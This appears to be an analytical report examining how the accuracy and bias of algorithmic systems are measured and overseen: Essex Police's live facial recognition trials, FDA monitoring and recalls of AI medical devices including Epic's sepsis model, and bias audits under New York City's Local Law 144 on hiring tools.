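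The finding on correct matches is based on many more events. Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the Cambridge study, told Wilding and Booth that a wanted person walking past cameras set up as they were in Essex is more likely to be identified if they are Black. He thought this should be investigated further. A higher rate of correct matches is a disadvantage for a suspect on the list, but it could mean that a missing child is found sooner.

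### Seven false alerts from three people

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested Corsight's software on recordings from 2022, when the volunteers each walked past police cameras about ten times among the ordinary crowd, for a total of 3,988 walks. To count false alerts, the laboratory compared the volunteers with about 180,000 police custody photographs of other people.

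At a threshold of 55, the software produced seven false alerts, from one Asian man, one Black man and one Black woman. The group averages imply that the woman accounted for five of the seven, so the software misidentified her on about half of her walks.

The number of walks is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence there is. The seven alerts involved only three people, and about 28% of the volunteers were Black. At that rate, at least two of the three would be Black about 19% of the time by chance. The result could have reached significance only if all three were Black, which would happen by chance 2% of the time. Treating the seven alerts as independent would make the evidence of bias look overwhelming, because six or more would involve Black volunteers only 0.2% of the time by chance.

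The laboratory avoided the first mistake by calculating a rate for each volunteer and comparing the group averages. It found no significant difference at a threshold of 55, but acknowledged that there were too few alerts to detect one. The result changes at lower thresholds, where there are more false alerts to compare.

| Threshold | Correct matches | False alerts | People affected | False alert rate, Black women | False alert rate, White people |
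|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 27 | 5.02% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 10 | 2.67% | 0% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 3 | 0.83% | 0% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 1 | 0.33% | 0% |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

At thresholds of 50 and below, the differences between groups are significant. At 40, the rate is 10.2% for Black women and 0.2% for White women. Raising the threshold removes the lower-scoring false alerts, but the few that remain still involve Black and Asian volunteers. The disparity seems more likely to continue at 55, with too few false alerts to confirm it, than to disappear between 50 and 55.

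Even so, the laboratory classed the software as equitable at 55. Its criteria require any statistically significant difference to have negligible consequences for the people affected. A difference that isn't significant passes automatically, so the standard is easier to meet with a smaller test, and almost any software would pass with ten volunteers. At 63, the laboratory found no variation between groups because nobody had a false alert. But it tested only 60 Black women, so up to 5% of Black women could still be prone to false alerts against those 180,000 photographs. The laboratory also published no separate rates for the 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity, much as New York City's law on hiring tools lets auditors leave out small groups.

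A better argument for the laboratory's verdict is that police watchlists are much shorter than 180,000 photographs. Essex's average about 2,000. False alerts fall roughly in proportion to the length of the list, so with 1,800 photographs and a threshold of 55, the rate for Black women would be about one in 12,000. At a threshold of 50, it would be about one in 3,750 with 1,800 photographs and one in 375 with 18,000. The laboratory called the results at 50 equitable with the shorter list but not with the longer one, because only the longer list's rate exceeds the suggested limit of one in 1,000. Its verdict is partly about how often anyone suffers a false alert, but a reader who sees only the word "equitable" may think it means that the groups fare equally.

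### Why the two studies could disagree

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In both, the software recognised Black participants more often, but only the Cambridge difference was statistically significant. In the laboratory's test, the software recognised Black men on 94.3% of their walks and White men on 86.5%. An overall comparison of the six groups by ethnicity and sex gave a 15% probability of differences that large arising by chance. But the gap between Black and White men is about three times its standard error, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 0.2% of the time. Bonferroni's correction for the fifteen possible pairs of groups raises that probability to only about 4%. Whether the laboratory's data show a difference therefore depends partly on the choice of test.

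The software recognised 84% of volunteers on 7 July 2022 and 93% on 28 July, when more of the Black volunteers took part. Their higher recognition rate may be partly due to the light or the camera positions that day.

Conditions could also explain why the software recognised 89% of people in the laboratory's study but only about half in the Cambridge study. The laboratory recorded its volunteers on sunny days, after staff had told them not to look down at their phones, and its watchlist photographs were custody-style portraits taken the same day. The Cambridge actors walked past Essex's own cameras in winter. When a system recognises nearly everyone, its recognition rates for different groups can't differ as much, so a gap of ten points in Chelmsford could shrink to three in the laboratory's recordings. It could also matter if the vans were running an earlier version than Apollo 4.

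Repeated walks may also have affected the Cambridge result. Its 2,251 observations come from 188 people, about twelve each, so an analysis that treated each observation as independent would overstate the statistical significance.

Essex's Data Ethics Committee (2025) saw both sets of results in November 2025. It advised the police not to ignore either study and to bring the two teams together to work out why their results differed. The force says it has used both studies and favoured neither.

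### The pause in Essex

Essex stopped using the cameras on 26 August 2025, after three false alerts in nine days. By then, the force had scanned 2,586,230 faces in a year, with 350 correct alerts and four false ones. Jennings describes all four false alerts. The first, in October 2024, came from a thumbnail image on the watchlist. Corsight reconfigured the software to reject such images, and Jennings wrote that this would prevent a repeat. Ten months later, the system accepted a 1.9-kilobyte photograph and produced another false alert. The next false match scored 55.19, barely above the threshold.

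The last false alert, which is harder to dismiss, scored 75.46 against a large side-on photograph of a missing child. In the laboratory's test, no false alert scored above 61, although the watchlist was about 90 times as long as a typical Essex one. A threshold of 63 would have prevented every false alert in that test, but not this one. The test used custody photographs, whereas police looking for a missing person often have to use whatever picture the family can provide.

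The test, however, overestimated the total number of false alerts. Its results imply about one false alert per 51,000 faces with a watchlist of 2,000, or about 50 over the year, but Essex recorded only four. The vans' cameras may have captured fewer clear views of faces than in the test, which would fit the low rate of correct matches in Chelmsford. Essex may also have counted some passers-by more than once, or officers may have dismissed some false alerts without recording them.

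The force has given more than one reason for the pause. Jennings links it to both the three false alerts and the Cambridge findings, but the force's public explanation in May 2026 mentions only Cambridge. In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, attributed the pause to "potential accuracy and bias risks". Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that the ICO told the force to reduce those risks before resuming.

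During the pause, Corsight raised the minimum size for the faces the system would compare and for the photographs it would accept. It also changed the algorithm to reduce the difference in correct matches. Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras* reported that Essex Police believe these changes corrected the problem. The force cites the supplier's confirmation of the improvement. Cambridge ran its test in February 2025 and Jennings dates the laboratory's test to May, so both appear to have examined the software before the change.

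The force also checked its own records and found no disparity in alerts, interventions or arrests, but it does not routinely record the ethnicity of people on its watchlists. If half of those arrested were Black, whether that was proportionate would depend on what share of the watchlist was Black. As with the Met's false alerts, interpreting these outcomes requires a denominator for each group.

Essex kept the threshold at 55 on the advice of Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser. He warned against going below 50 except in an emergency, and against going above 55 because the cameras would miss more offenders. Big Brother Watch (2026) accused the force of taking the company's claims at face value and using an untested system on 2.5 million people. The ICO wants every force to test routinely for bias in the software, its training data and the watchlists. It later made 107 recommendations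 to five forces it had audited, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

Essex Police resumed using live facial recognition in April 2026. Over the next 22 deployments, the cameras scanned 353,000 faces and raised 173 alerts, none of them false, according to a company announcement in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. Before the pause, the software raised about one false alert per 647,000 faces. Even if Corsight had changed nothing, there would have been a 58% chance of no false alerts in 353,000 scans. The zero-failure bound on the false-alert rate is about one in 118,000 faces, so the software could have become five times worse. Officers also intervened after only 143 of the 173 alerts. Unless they identified the other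 30 people in some other way, the claim that those 30 alerts were correct rests on comparing photographs.

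## Medical AI and the reports that hospitals send in

Essex Police could check an alert within minutes by talking to the person the cameras had picked out, but when medical software misreads a scan, the error may not come to light for months, if ever. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, relies heavily on manufacturers and hospitals to notice and report such failures.

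### How an AI device reaches the market

Under US law, AI counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025). The FDA doesn't usually regulate tools for scheduling or billing. Nearly all AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one. The manufacturer can test its software on old scans and doesn't have to run a prospective study, which follows patients from the start of the test onwards. A new kind of device can go through the De Novo route, which requires independent proof that it is safe and effective.

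Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, objects that 510(k) lets gaps in the evidence carry over from one device to the next, because the older device used for comparison may itself have had little testing. Of the 1,357 AI devices on the market by December 2025, Lunde could link 34 to a registered prospective trial, and only three to an evaluation of outcomes such as death or readmission. Some devices don't need a trial of that kind; software that measures the heart on a scan, for example, mostly has to measure it correctly. But many devices also lack a public study of how well they perform. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 505 devices with a clinical performance study, 218 without one and 180 for which they found no information.

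### Recalls and missing studies

A manufacturer that discovers a fault may recall the device, which can mean correcting it or withdrawing it. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched the 950 AI devices on the FDA's list to its recall records in November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices (6.3%), and 109 of these recalls concerned diagnostic or measurement errors.

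Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the figure for all 510(k) devices. The study's timing inflates this figure, because devices cleared in 2023 had no time for a late recall. But the study's survival analysis allows for this and shows a similar pattern. About 3.4% of devices were first recalled within a year, another 3.1% in the next two years and 1.7% in the two years after that.

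After adjusting for company type, clearance year and medical specialty, Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. The Department of Health and Human Services told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

The later study by Ren and colleagues found a weaker link. Companies had recalled 43 of its 903 devices by August 2024, including 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. Adjusting for other characteristics removed much of this gap. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlapped widely. Recall rates differed more by hardware, with companies recalling 12.1% of the devices that combined software with equipment and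 2.1% of those that were only software.

The adjustment may have gone too far, because it included the problems that users and manufacturers had reported. If poor testing causes problems that lead to recalls, adjusting for those problems removes part of the effect being measured. The link between missing studies and recalls is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

A recall also requires somebody to find the fault. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may press these companies to launch too early. Their products may also have more users who could notice a fault.

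### What the FDA's database contains

The FDA collects reports of harm in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and malfunctions that would likely cause either if they happened again. Importers and hospitals also have reporting duties, and health workers can report voluntarily.

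Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and found 943 reports. Two products accounted for 63% of them: a machine that identifies microbes (319 reports) and a blood-glucose monitor that works with a phone app (275). (The paper also states that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but in its own table the top four product types account for only 82%.)

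None of the 943 reports included the location of the event, and 32% lacked the date, compared with 22% of reports for medical devices in general. The category on a report can also be misleading. Two reports about the glucose monitor were categorized as "death", but the text of each gave no reason to blame the device. In another case, a heart analysis missed a problem and the patient later needed urgent care. The company reported an injury, then traced the error to one of its analysts, not the software. A remote patient monitoring system had only two reports, but both were about its failure to send emergency alerts to the right people.

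The legal idea of a malfunction also fits AI poorly. If software gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, that case alone isn't evidence of a fault, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If the software gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly overestimating the risk, but no single patient's case would prompt anyone to report it. Doctors who find a tool useless may also just ignore it, as Babic and colleagues point out, in which case nobody files a report.

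### Why ten reports give no failure rate

Suppose that a device has *N* uses, that it fails in a fraction *p* of them, and that people report a fraction *q* of the failures. The expected number of reports is

*N* × *p* × *q*

Ten reports are therefore consistent with very different failure rates.

| Uses | Share of failures reported | Failures behind the ten reports | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
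| 10,000 | All | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 10 million | All | 10 | 1 in a million |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

MAUDE doesn't include *N*, the equivalent of the miles that Waymo publishes, or *q*, the share of failures that are reported. *q* is even harder to find than *N* because it depends on failures that nobody reported. In 1986, before hospitals were legally required to report, US congressional auditors estimated that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. The requirement has presumably raised that share, but a wrong prediction is often harder to notice than a broken pump.

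Companies also differ in the share of problems they report. Babic and colleagues suggest that the two products with the most reports may have so many simply because their manufacturers are unusually diligent. If so, ranking devices by their number of reports would penalize the companies that follow the rules best.

An absence of reports is weak evidence of safety. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries, and found nothing for 826 of their 903 devices. Yet companies had recalled 22 of those 826, just over half of all the recalled devices. The search relied on matching names, so it may have missed some reports. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), 5.2% of AI devices had a reported adverse event, a lower share than for other 510(k) devices. This may be because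 AI devices are safer, have fewer users, or fail in ways that are harder to see.

### When treatment hides the outcome

Comparing every prediction with what happened to the patient may not avoid these problems, because predictions influence treatment, and treatment changes what happens. For example, a hospital might use software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 would develop it if nobody intervened. The software raises 100 alerts, of which 50 are right, and misses the other 50 cases.

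Doctors give antibiotics to the 100 patients with alerts, and 30 of the 50 who were heading for sepsis never develop it. The record then shows only 20 cases of sepsis, and the 30 patients whom the alerts may have saved look the same as false alarms.

Doctors have less reason to order tests for patients without alerts. If 25 of the 50 missed patients recover without a diagnosis, or die with a different one on their records, the hospital counts only 25 misses.

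| What affects the record | Alerts that look right | Cases that the software seems to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the true figures) | 50% | 50% |
| Treatment prevents 30 cases | 20% | 29% |
| 25 misses go undiagnosed | 50% | 67% |
| Both | 20% | 44% |

Treatment makes the software look worse and missing diagnoses make it look better, so the hospital can't tell whether it is overestimating or underestimating the share of cases the software catches. More records of the same kind wouldn't help. If the developer retrained the software on them, the software could also learn to give lower scores to the patients whom treatment had saved.

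One solution is to run the software silently for a few months before launch, so that its scores are recorded but can't affect anyone's care. Doctors will still treat patients they suspect of having sepsis. To find the cases the software missed, the hospital can test a random sample of the patients it didn't flag. Testing 90 of the 900 should find about five of the 50 missed cases, enough for a rough estimate.

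### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted a sepsis model from Epic, the country's largest supplier of electronic health records, before outside researchers published a large test of it. Epic sold the model without FDA clearance, so it does not appear on the lists of cleared devices. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the threshold tested, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly.

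Epic replied that hospitals need to tune its sepsis model before they use it. In 2022 it overhauled the model to use a more standard definition of sepsis and rely less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. It also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it.

A 2024 study in *NEJM AI*, also from Michigan, shows why the antibiotic orders mattered. Kamran and colleagues tested the original model on about 77,000 hospital stays. When they used only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, the model ranked a patient who would develop sepsis above one who wouldn't about 62% of the time. When they also left out scores from after doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis, for example by ordering a blood culture, the model did no better than chance, so much of its apparent accuracy had come from what doctors had already done. These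 results apply to the original model, and a hospital that uses the newer one still has to test it on its own patients.

### How many hospitals test their models

Nong and colleagues (2025), writing in *Health Affairs*, used a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals to study how often hospitals test their predictive models. About 65% of US hospitals used such models, and 79% of those got models from the supplier of their electronic records, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*. Among the users, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reported that testing was more common at hospitals that had built their own models, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger system.

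ASTP/ONC, the federal office for health information technology, published a more detailed breakdown of the same survey and its 2024 successor, which gives reason to doubt that 56% of these hospitals never test for bias.

| Tested on local data | All or most models | Some or a few | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 2023 | 63% | 17% | not given |
| Accuracy, 2024 | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias, 2023 | 44% | 29% | not given |
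| Bias, 2024 | 57% | 17% | 21% |

Nong's 61% and 44% probably include only hospitals in the "all or most" column, because they nearly match the 2023 figures for that column. If so, another 29% had tested at least a few models for bias.

By 2024, 82% of hospitals that used predictive AI reported testing at least some of their models for accuracy, about 3% reported testing none, and 15% didn't know. Only 51% of hospitals answered the survey. ASTP/ONC weighted the answers to account for differences such as size and ownership, but weighting can't correct for hospitals that didn't respond because they had done no testing. If the hospitals that didn't respond used AI as often as the others and tested none of it, the 82% would fall to about 42%. The survey also asked what proportion of its models each hospital had tested, but the answers don't show how many patients each test included.

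Having few patients seriously limits what a small hospital can learn about its model, even if it is willing to pay for testing. Suppose it admits 1,000 patients a year and 70 develop sepsis. If its model catches a third of those 70, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, which is good enough to expose a poor model. But if seven of the 70 belong to an ethnic minority and the model catches two of them, the true share for that group could be anywhere from 4% to 71%, so a year of testing would tell the hospital almost nothing about bias.

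### The FDA's questions and the cost of answering them

In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on AI devices, which advises that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan" (quoted in *From Bench to Bedside*). On 30 September (Covington, 2025), the agency asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), it acknowledged that many devices are evaluated mainly through retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how the devices will behave as patients and medical practice change. The agency asked which measures hospitals and companies use, where their data come from, what prompts a closer look, and how staff affect a device's performance. It was most interested in methods already in use on a large scale. The request proposed no new rules, and comments closed on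 1 December 2025.

In August 2026 the agency followed with a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text or other content. FDA (2026) proposes testing these devices somewhat as medical schools test doctors, and monitoring riskier products more closely. Manufacturers might also have to monitor the general-purpose model their software is built on, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The discussion paper sets no requirements either. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

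Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That could bring useful devices to patients sooner, but it would not be worth the added risk if monitoring still meant waiting for reports to reach MAUDE, because a device could fail often without anyone filing one.

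Better monitoring takes money and staff time. Paragon Health Institute (2025), a think tank, argues that hospitals won't adopt monitoring that is too expensive or burdensome. It would focus monitoring on devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients, and leave the rest to existing safety procedures. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device manufacturers, who would bear much of the cost, but cost is also a problem for small hospitals. In 2024 only 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86% of those in larger systems. Requiring each hospital to run its own full evaluation could widen that gap.

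Babic and colleagues would put more of the work on manufacturers, which would report every quarter on their devices' performance and on changes in how and where hospitals use them. Manufacturers can also produce more precise estimates by combining results from many hospitals. If 100 small hospitals each contributed seven minority patients with sepsis, the margin of error for that group would shrink to about four percentage points, or somewhat more if the model's performance varied between hospitals. Manufacturers could also publish how often doctors use each device, which software can usually count automatically. Ten confirmed failures in 10 million uses would then mean a failure rate of at least one in a million, although the true rate could be much higher if most failures went unreported.

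## New York City's law on hiring tools

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which covers software that employers use to screen job applicants. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city has no list of the screening software in use, whereas the FDA can at least list the AI devices it has cleared for sale. Each employer decides whether the law covers its own software, and the agency in charge, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), relies mostly on complaints to learn about violations.

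### What employers have to do

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, rank or classify candidates for a job or promotion, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the second condition to cases where the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people.

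The law covers a CV-scoring tool if an employer gives it 40% of the weight in its decisions, and an interview and work experience 30% each. If the employer lowers the tool's weight to 33% and raises the interview's to 34%, the law no longer covers the tool, although the same software still scores applicants. Nobody outside the company can see the weights.

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on the employment section of its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The law doesn't require any specific action based on the audit's results, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), though other laws against discrimination still apply. Illinois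 law goes further and has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

Local Law 144 allows a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Under the penalty schedule in the Rules of the City of New York, an employer pays $375 for the first violation, $1,350 for the second and $1,500 for each one after that. Each day an employer uses an unaudited tool is a separate violation.

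DCWP asks anyone who complains to give the name and type of the tool and to explain the suspected violation. An applicant is unlikely to know that an employer used a tool if the employer sent no notice.

### Six applicants out of twenty

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. For tools that give scores, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. They calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.

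Federal agencies have long used a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio, but employers know that publishing a ratio below 0.8 could lead to a lawsuit.

If a tool selects 6 of 20 applicants from one group and 400 of 1,000 from another, the smaller group's impact ratio is

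(6/20)/(400/1,000) = 0.30/0.40 = 0.75

The impact ratio of 0.75 is below 0.8, but the smaller group's selection rate is very uncertain because it is based on only 20 people. The exact 95% interval for 6 out of 20 runs from 12% to 54%. Dividing both ends by the larger group's rate of 40% gives impact ratios from about 0.30 to 1.36, even if that 40% is treated as certain. The tool could be selecting the smaller group at less than a third of the larger group's rate, or at a higher rate than the larger group.

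If the tool selected everyone at a 40% rate, it would still pick six or fewer of the 20 people in the smaller group about a quarter of the time, putting the ratio below 0.8. If it really selected that group at 30%, it would pick seven or more about 39% of the time, and the ratio would look acceptable.

The 20 applicants make up just under 2% of the 1,020, so the rule allows the auditor to leave out their impact ratio. The auditor must justify the omission and still publish the number of applicants and their selection rate. A reader could calculate the 0.75 from the selection rates, but someone who checked only the column of ratios would miss it.

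Including the ratio wouldn't settle whether the tool is biased. Even if the larger group's rate were known to be exactly 40% and the smaller group's true rate were 30%, an auditor would need about 140 applicants from the smaller group for an 80% chance of showing that its rate was lower. For the same chance of showing that the ratio was below 0.8, the auditor would need about 3,300, because 30% is only two points below the 32% that the four-fifths rule would accept. The city's rule helps by letting auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool. However, combined data can hide bias at an employer that sets a different passing score.

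The 2% threshold is a poor guide to which ratios are reliable, because it depends on a group's share of the applicants rather than its size. In a pool of a million applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 19,000, even though the margin of error on its ratio would be only about 2% at a selection rate of 40%. In one of the worked examples in the city's rule, which has 168 applicants, the auditor can't leave out groups of four people, because four is 2.4% of 168.

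A small group can also change the ratios of all the others. In the same example, three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men score above the median, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest scoring rate. If the fourth had too, the highest rate would have risen from 75% to 100%, and every other group's ratio would have fallen by a quarter. A minimum number of applicants per group would avoid some of these problems, and auditors could report a margin of error with every ratio.

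### 391 employers and 18 audits

Wright and colleagues looked at how many employers were publishing audits a few months after enforcement began. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed pages of 391 employers, as a job seeker might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and recorded anything that might be an audit or a notice, which the researchers then checked.

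| | Employers | Published an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice. This count doesn't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer may have no audit on its website because it doesn't use such a tool, or because it has decided that its tool falls outside the law. It may be unaware of the law or still waiting for an auditor. It may also have paid for an audit and kept it private, or posted it where the students couldn't find it. An employer with no notice online may have complied by sending notices by email or post, which the students wouldn't have received because they didn't apply for any jobs.

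Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Researchers can't calculate the share of covered employers that comply because they don't know how many the law covers. The share that had published an audit was about 5% if the law covered all 391 employers, and 100% if it covered only the 18 that published one. Even some of those 18 may have had no duty to publish. One posted its audit with a long disclaimer saying it believed the law didn't apply to its tool.

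The researchers also emailed employers through Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. If the 26 were typical, the law would cover about 45 of the 391 employers, and 40% of those would have published an audit. That estimate depends on only the other three employers, and all 26 judged for themselves whether the law applied to them. The replies also revealed two audits that the students' search had missed.

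The sample wasn't typical of the city either. The researchers started with companies that had hired Cornell graduates, then added large internship providers and employers whose audits they had found in a pilot study. Including employers known to have published audits would tend to make the 5% figure too high for employers of this kind, while the audits the students missed would make it too low.

Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that reduces information about job seekers to a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. Investigators could then tell whether the law applied by examining the software, without knowing how much weight the employer gave each factor in a hiring decision. They would still need to know which employers had such software. The city has a similar problem with its own AI tools because it relies on its agencies to report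 what they use, according to City & State (2026).

### What the published audits leave out

If employers tend to hold back bad audit results, the published audits make hiring tools look fairer than they are. In the audits that Wright and colleagues found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. In a companion study, however, people who worked in the audit industry said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, failed the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also said that some of their clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

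*Auditing the Audits* (2025), by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, reports less favourable results from a larger collection. Of 116 audits published by early November 2024, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the 53% is a share of audits, while the earlier nine in 386 is a share of individual ratios. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio had an independent 2.3% chance (nine in 386) of falling below 0.8, about 42% of full audits would include at least one low ratio. Some of those low ratios would be due to chance in small groups.

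About 20% of the impact ratios in the earlier study were missing because the group made up less than 2% of the data, and most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous groups. In the city's own example of a selection tool, with 2,571 applicants, an auditor could leave out four of the 23 ratios, all for Native American or Pacific Islander applicants. One of the four is the ratio for Native American women, which is 0.79. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in this group, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

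Another gap comes from applicants who don't state their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked this information for some applicants. In several, the applicants without it far outnumbered those included. DCWP forbids auditors to guess the missing details or infer them with software. Auditors have to publish the number of people in the unknown category but don't have to report how many of them the tool selected.

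Gerchick and colleagues calculated worst-case bounds for the missing applicants. If *x* applicants are unknown, they assume that all of them could belong to the group in question and that the tool could have selected none or all of them. The group's selection rate then lies between

selected/(applicants + *x*) and (selected + *x*)/(applicants + *x*)

Suppose another 50 applicants in the worked example had not stated their race. The small group's selection rate could then be anywhere from 6/70 (9%) to 56/70 (80%). With the other group's rate still at 40%, the impact ratio could range from 0.21 to 2.0. This range doesn't include the uncertainty from having only 20 known applicants.

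By this method, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. They recommend that auditors also report how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. If the tool had selected 20 of the 50 in the example, the range would narrow to 0.30 to 1.63. The ratio would be 0.30 if the 30 rejected applicants all belonged to the small group, and 1.63 if the 20 selected ones did.

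Some audits use no data from real applicants. The rule allows test data when an employer has too little data from actual use, and DCWP sets no requirements for how auditors generate this test data. About 16% of the audit reports used it, and in some cases the auditor had created applicants' scores with a random-number function. Such scores favour no group except by chance, so an audit based on them can't show whether the tool is biased.

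### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, describe these as potential violations of the law's requirements, and one company may have had several. The problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. If the 17 problems were at 17 different companies, just over half of the 32 were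 affected. If each affected company had three or four, only five companies were affected, or 16%.

Both reviews covered the same 32 companies, so their results differed because of what each check could detect. If all 17 problems were real and included the one DCWP found, DCWP's reviews detected one in 17, or about 6%. If only five were real, the detection rate would be 20%. The Comptroller's staff may also have missed some problems, which would make the true rate lower.

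DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation when deciding whether a company had violated the law. A reviewer who checks only that a web page contains an audit won't notice if the auditor had a financial interest in the tool, no matter how many companies they review.

The review also covered only companies that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, had listed in publications as having published audits. These 32 companies did not include those most likely to be breaking the law, which used a covered tool and published nothing. Neither the count of one problem nor the count of 17 measures how common violations are among the city's employers.

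DCWP was supposed to learn about the other companies through complaints. The Comptroller's staff tested this by calling 311, the city's information and complaint line. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Many went to other agencies, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. The precision of the 75% figure depends on how many calls the staff made. If 3 out of 4 calls failed to reach DCWP, the result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. If 15 out of 20 failed, the range would be 51% to 91%. In either case, a low number of complaints is weak evidence that few people tried to complain.

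### The agency's reply and the record since

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. But its reviews missed most of the potential problems and many complaints were misdirected, so the lack of evidence is weak support for the view that non-compliance is not widespread.

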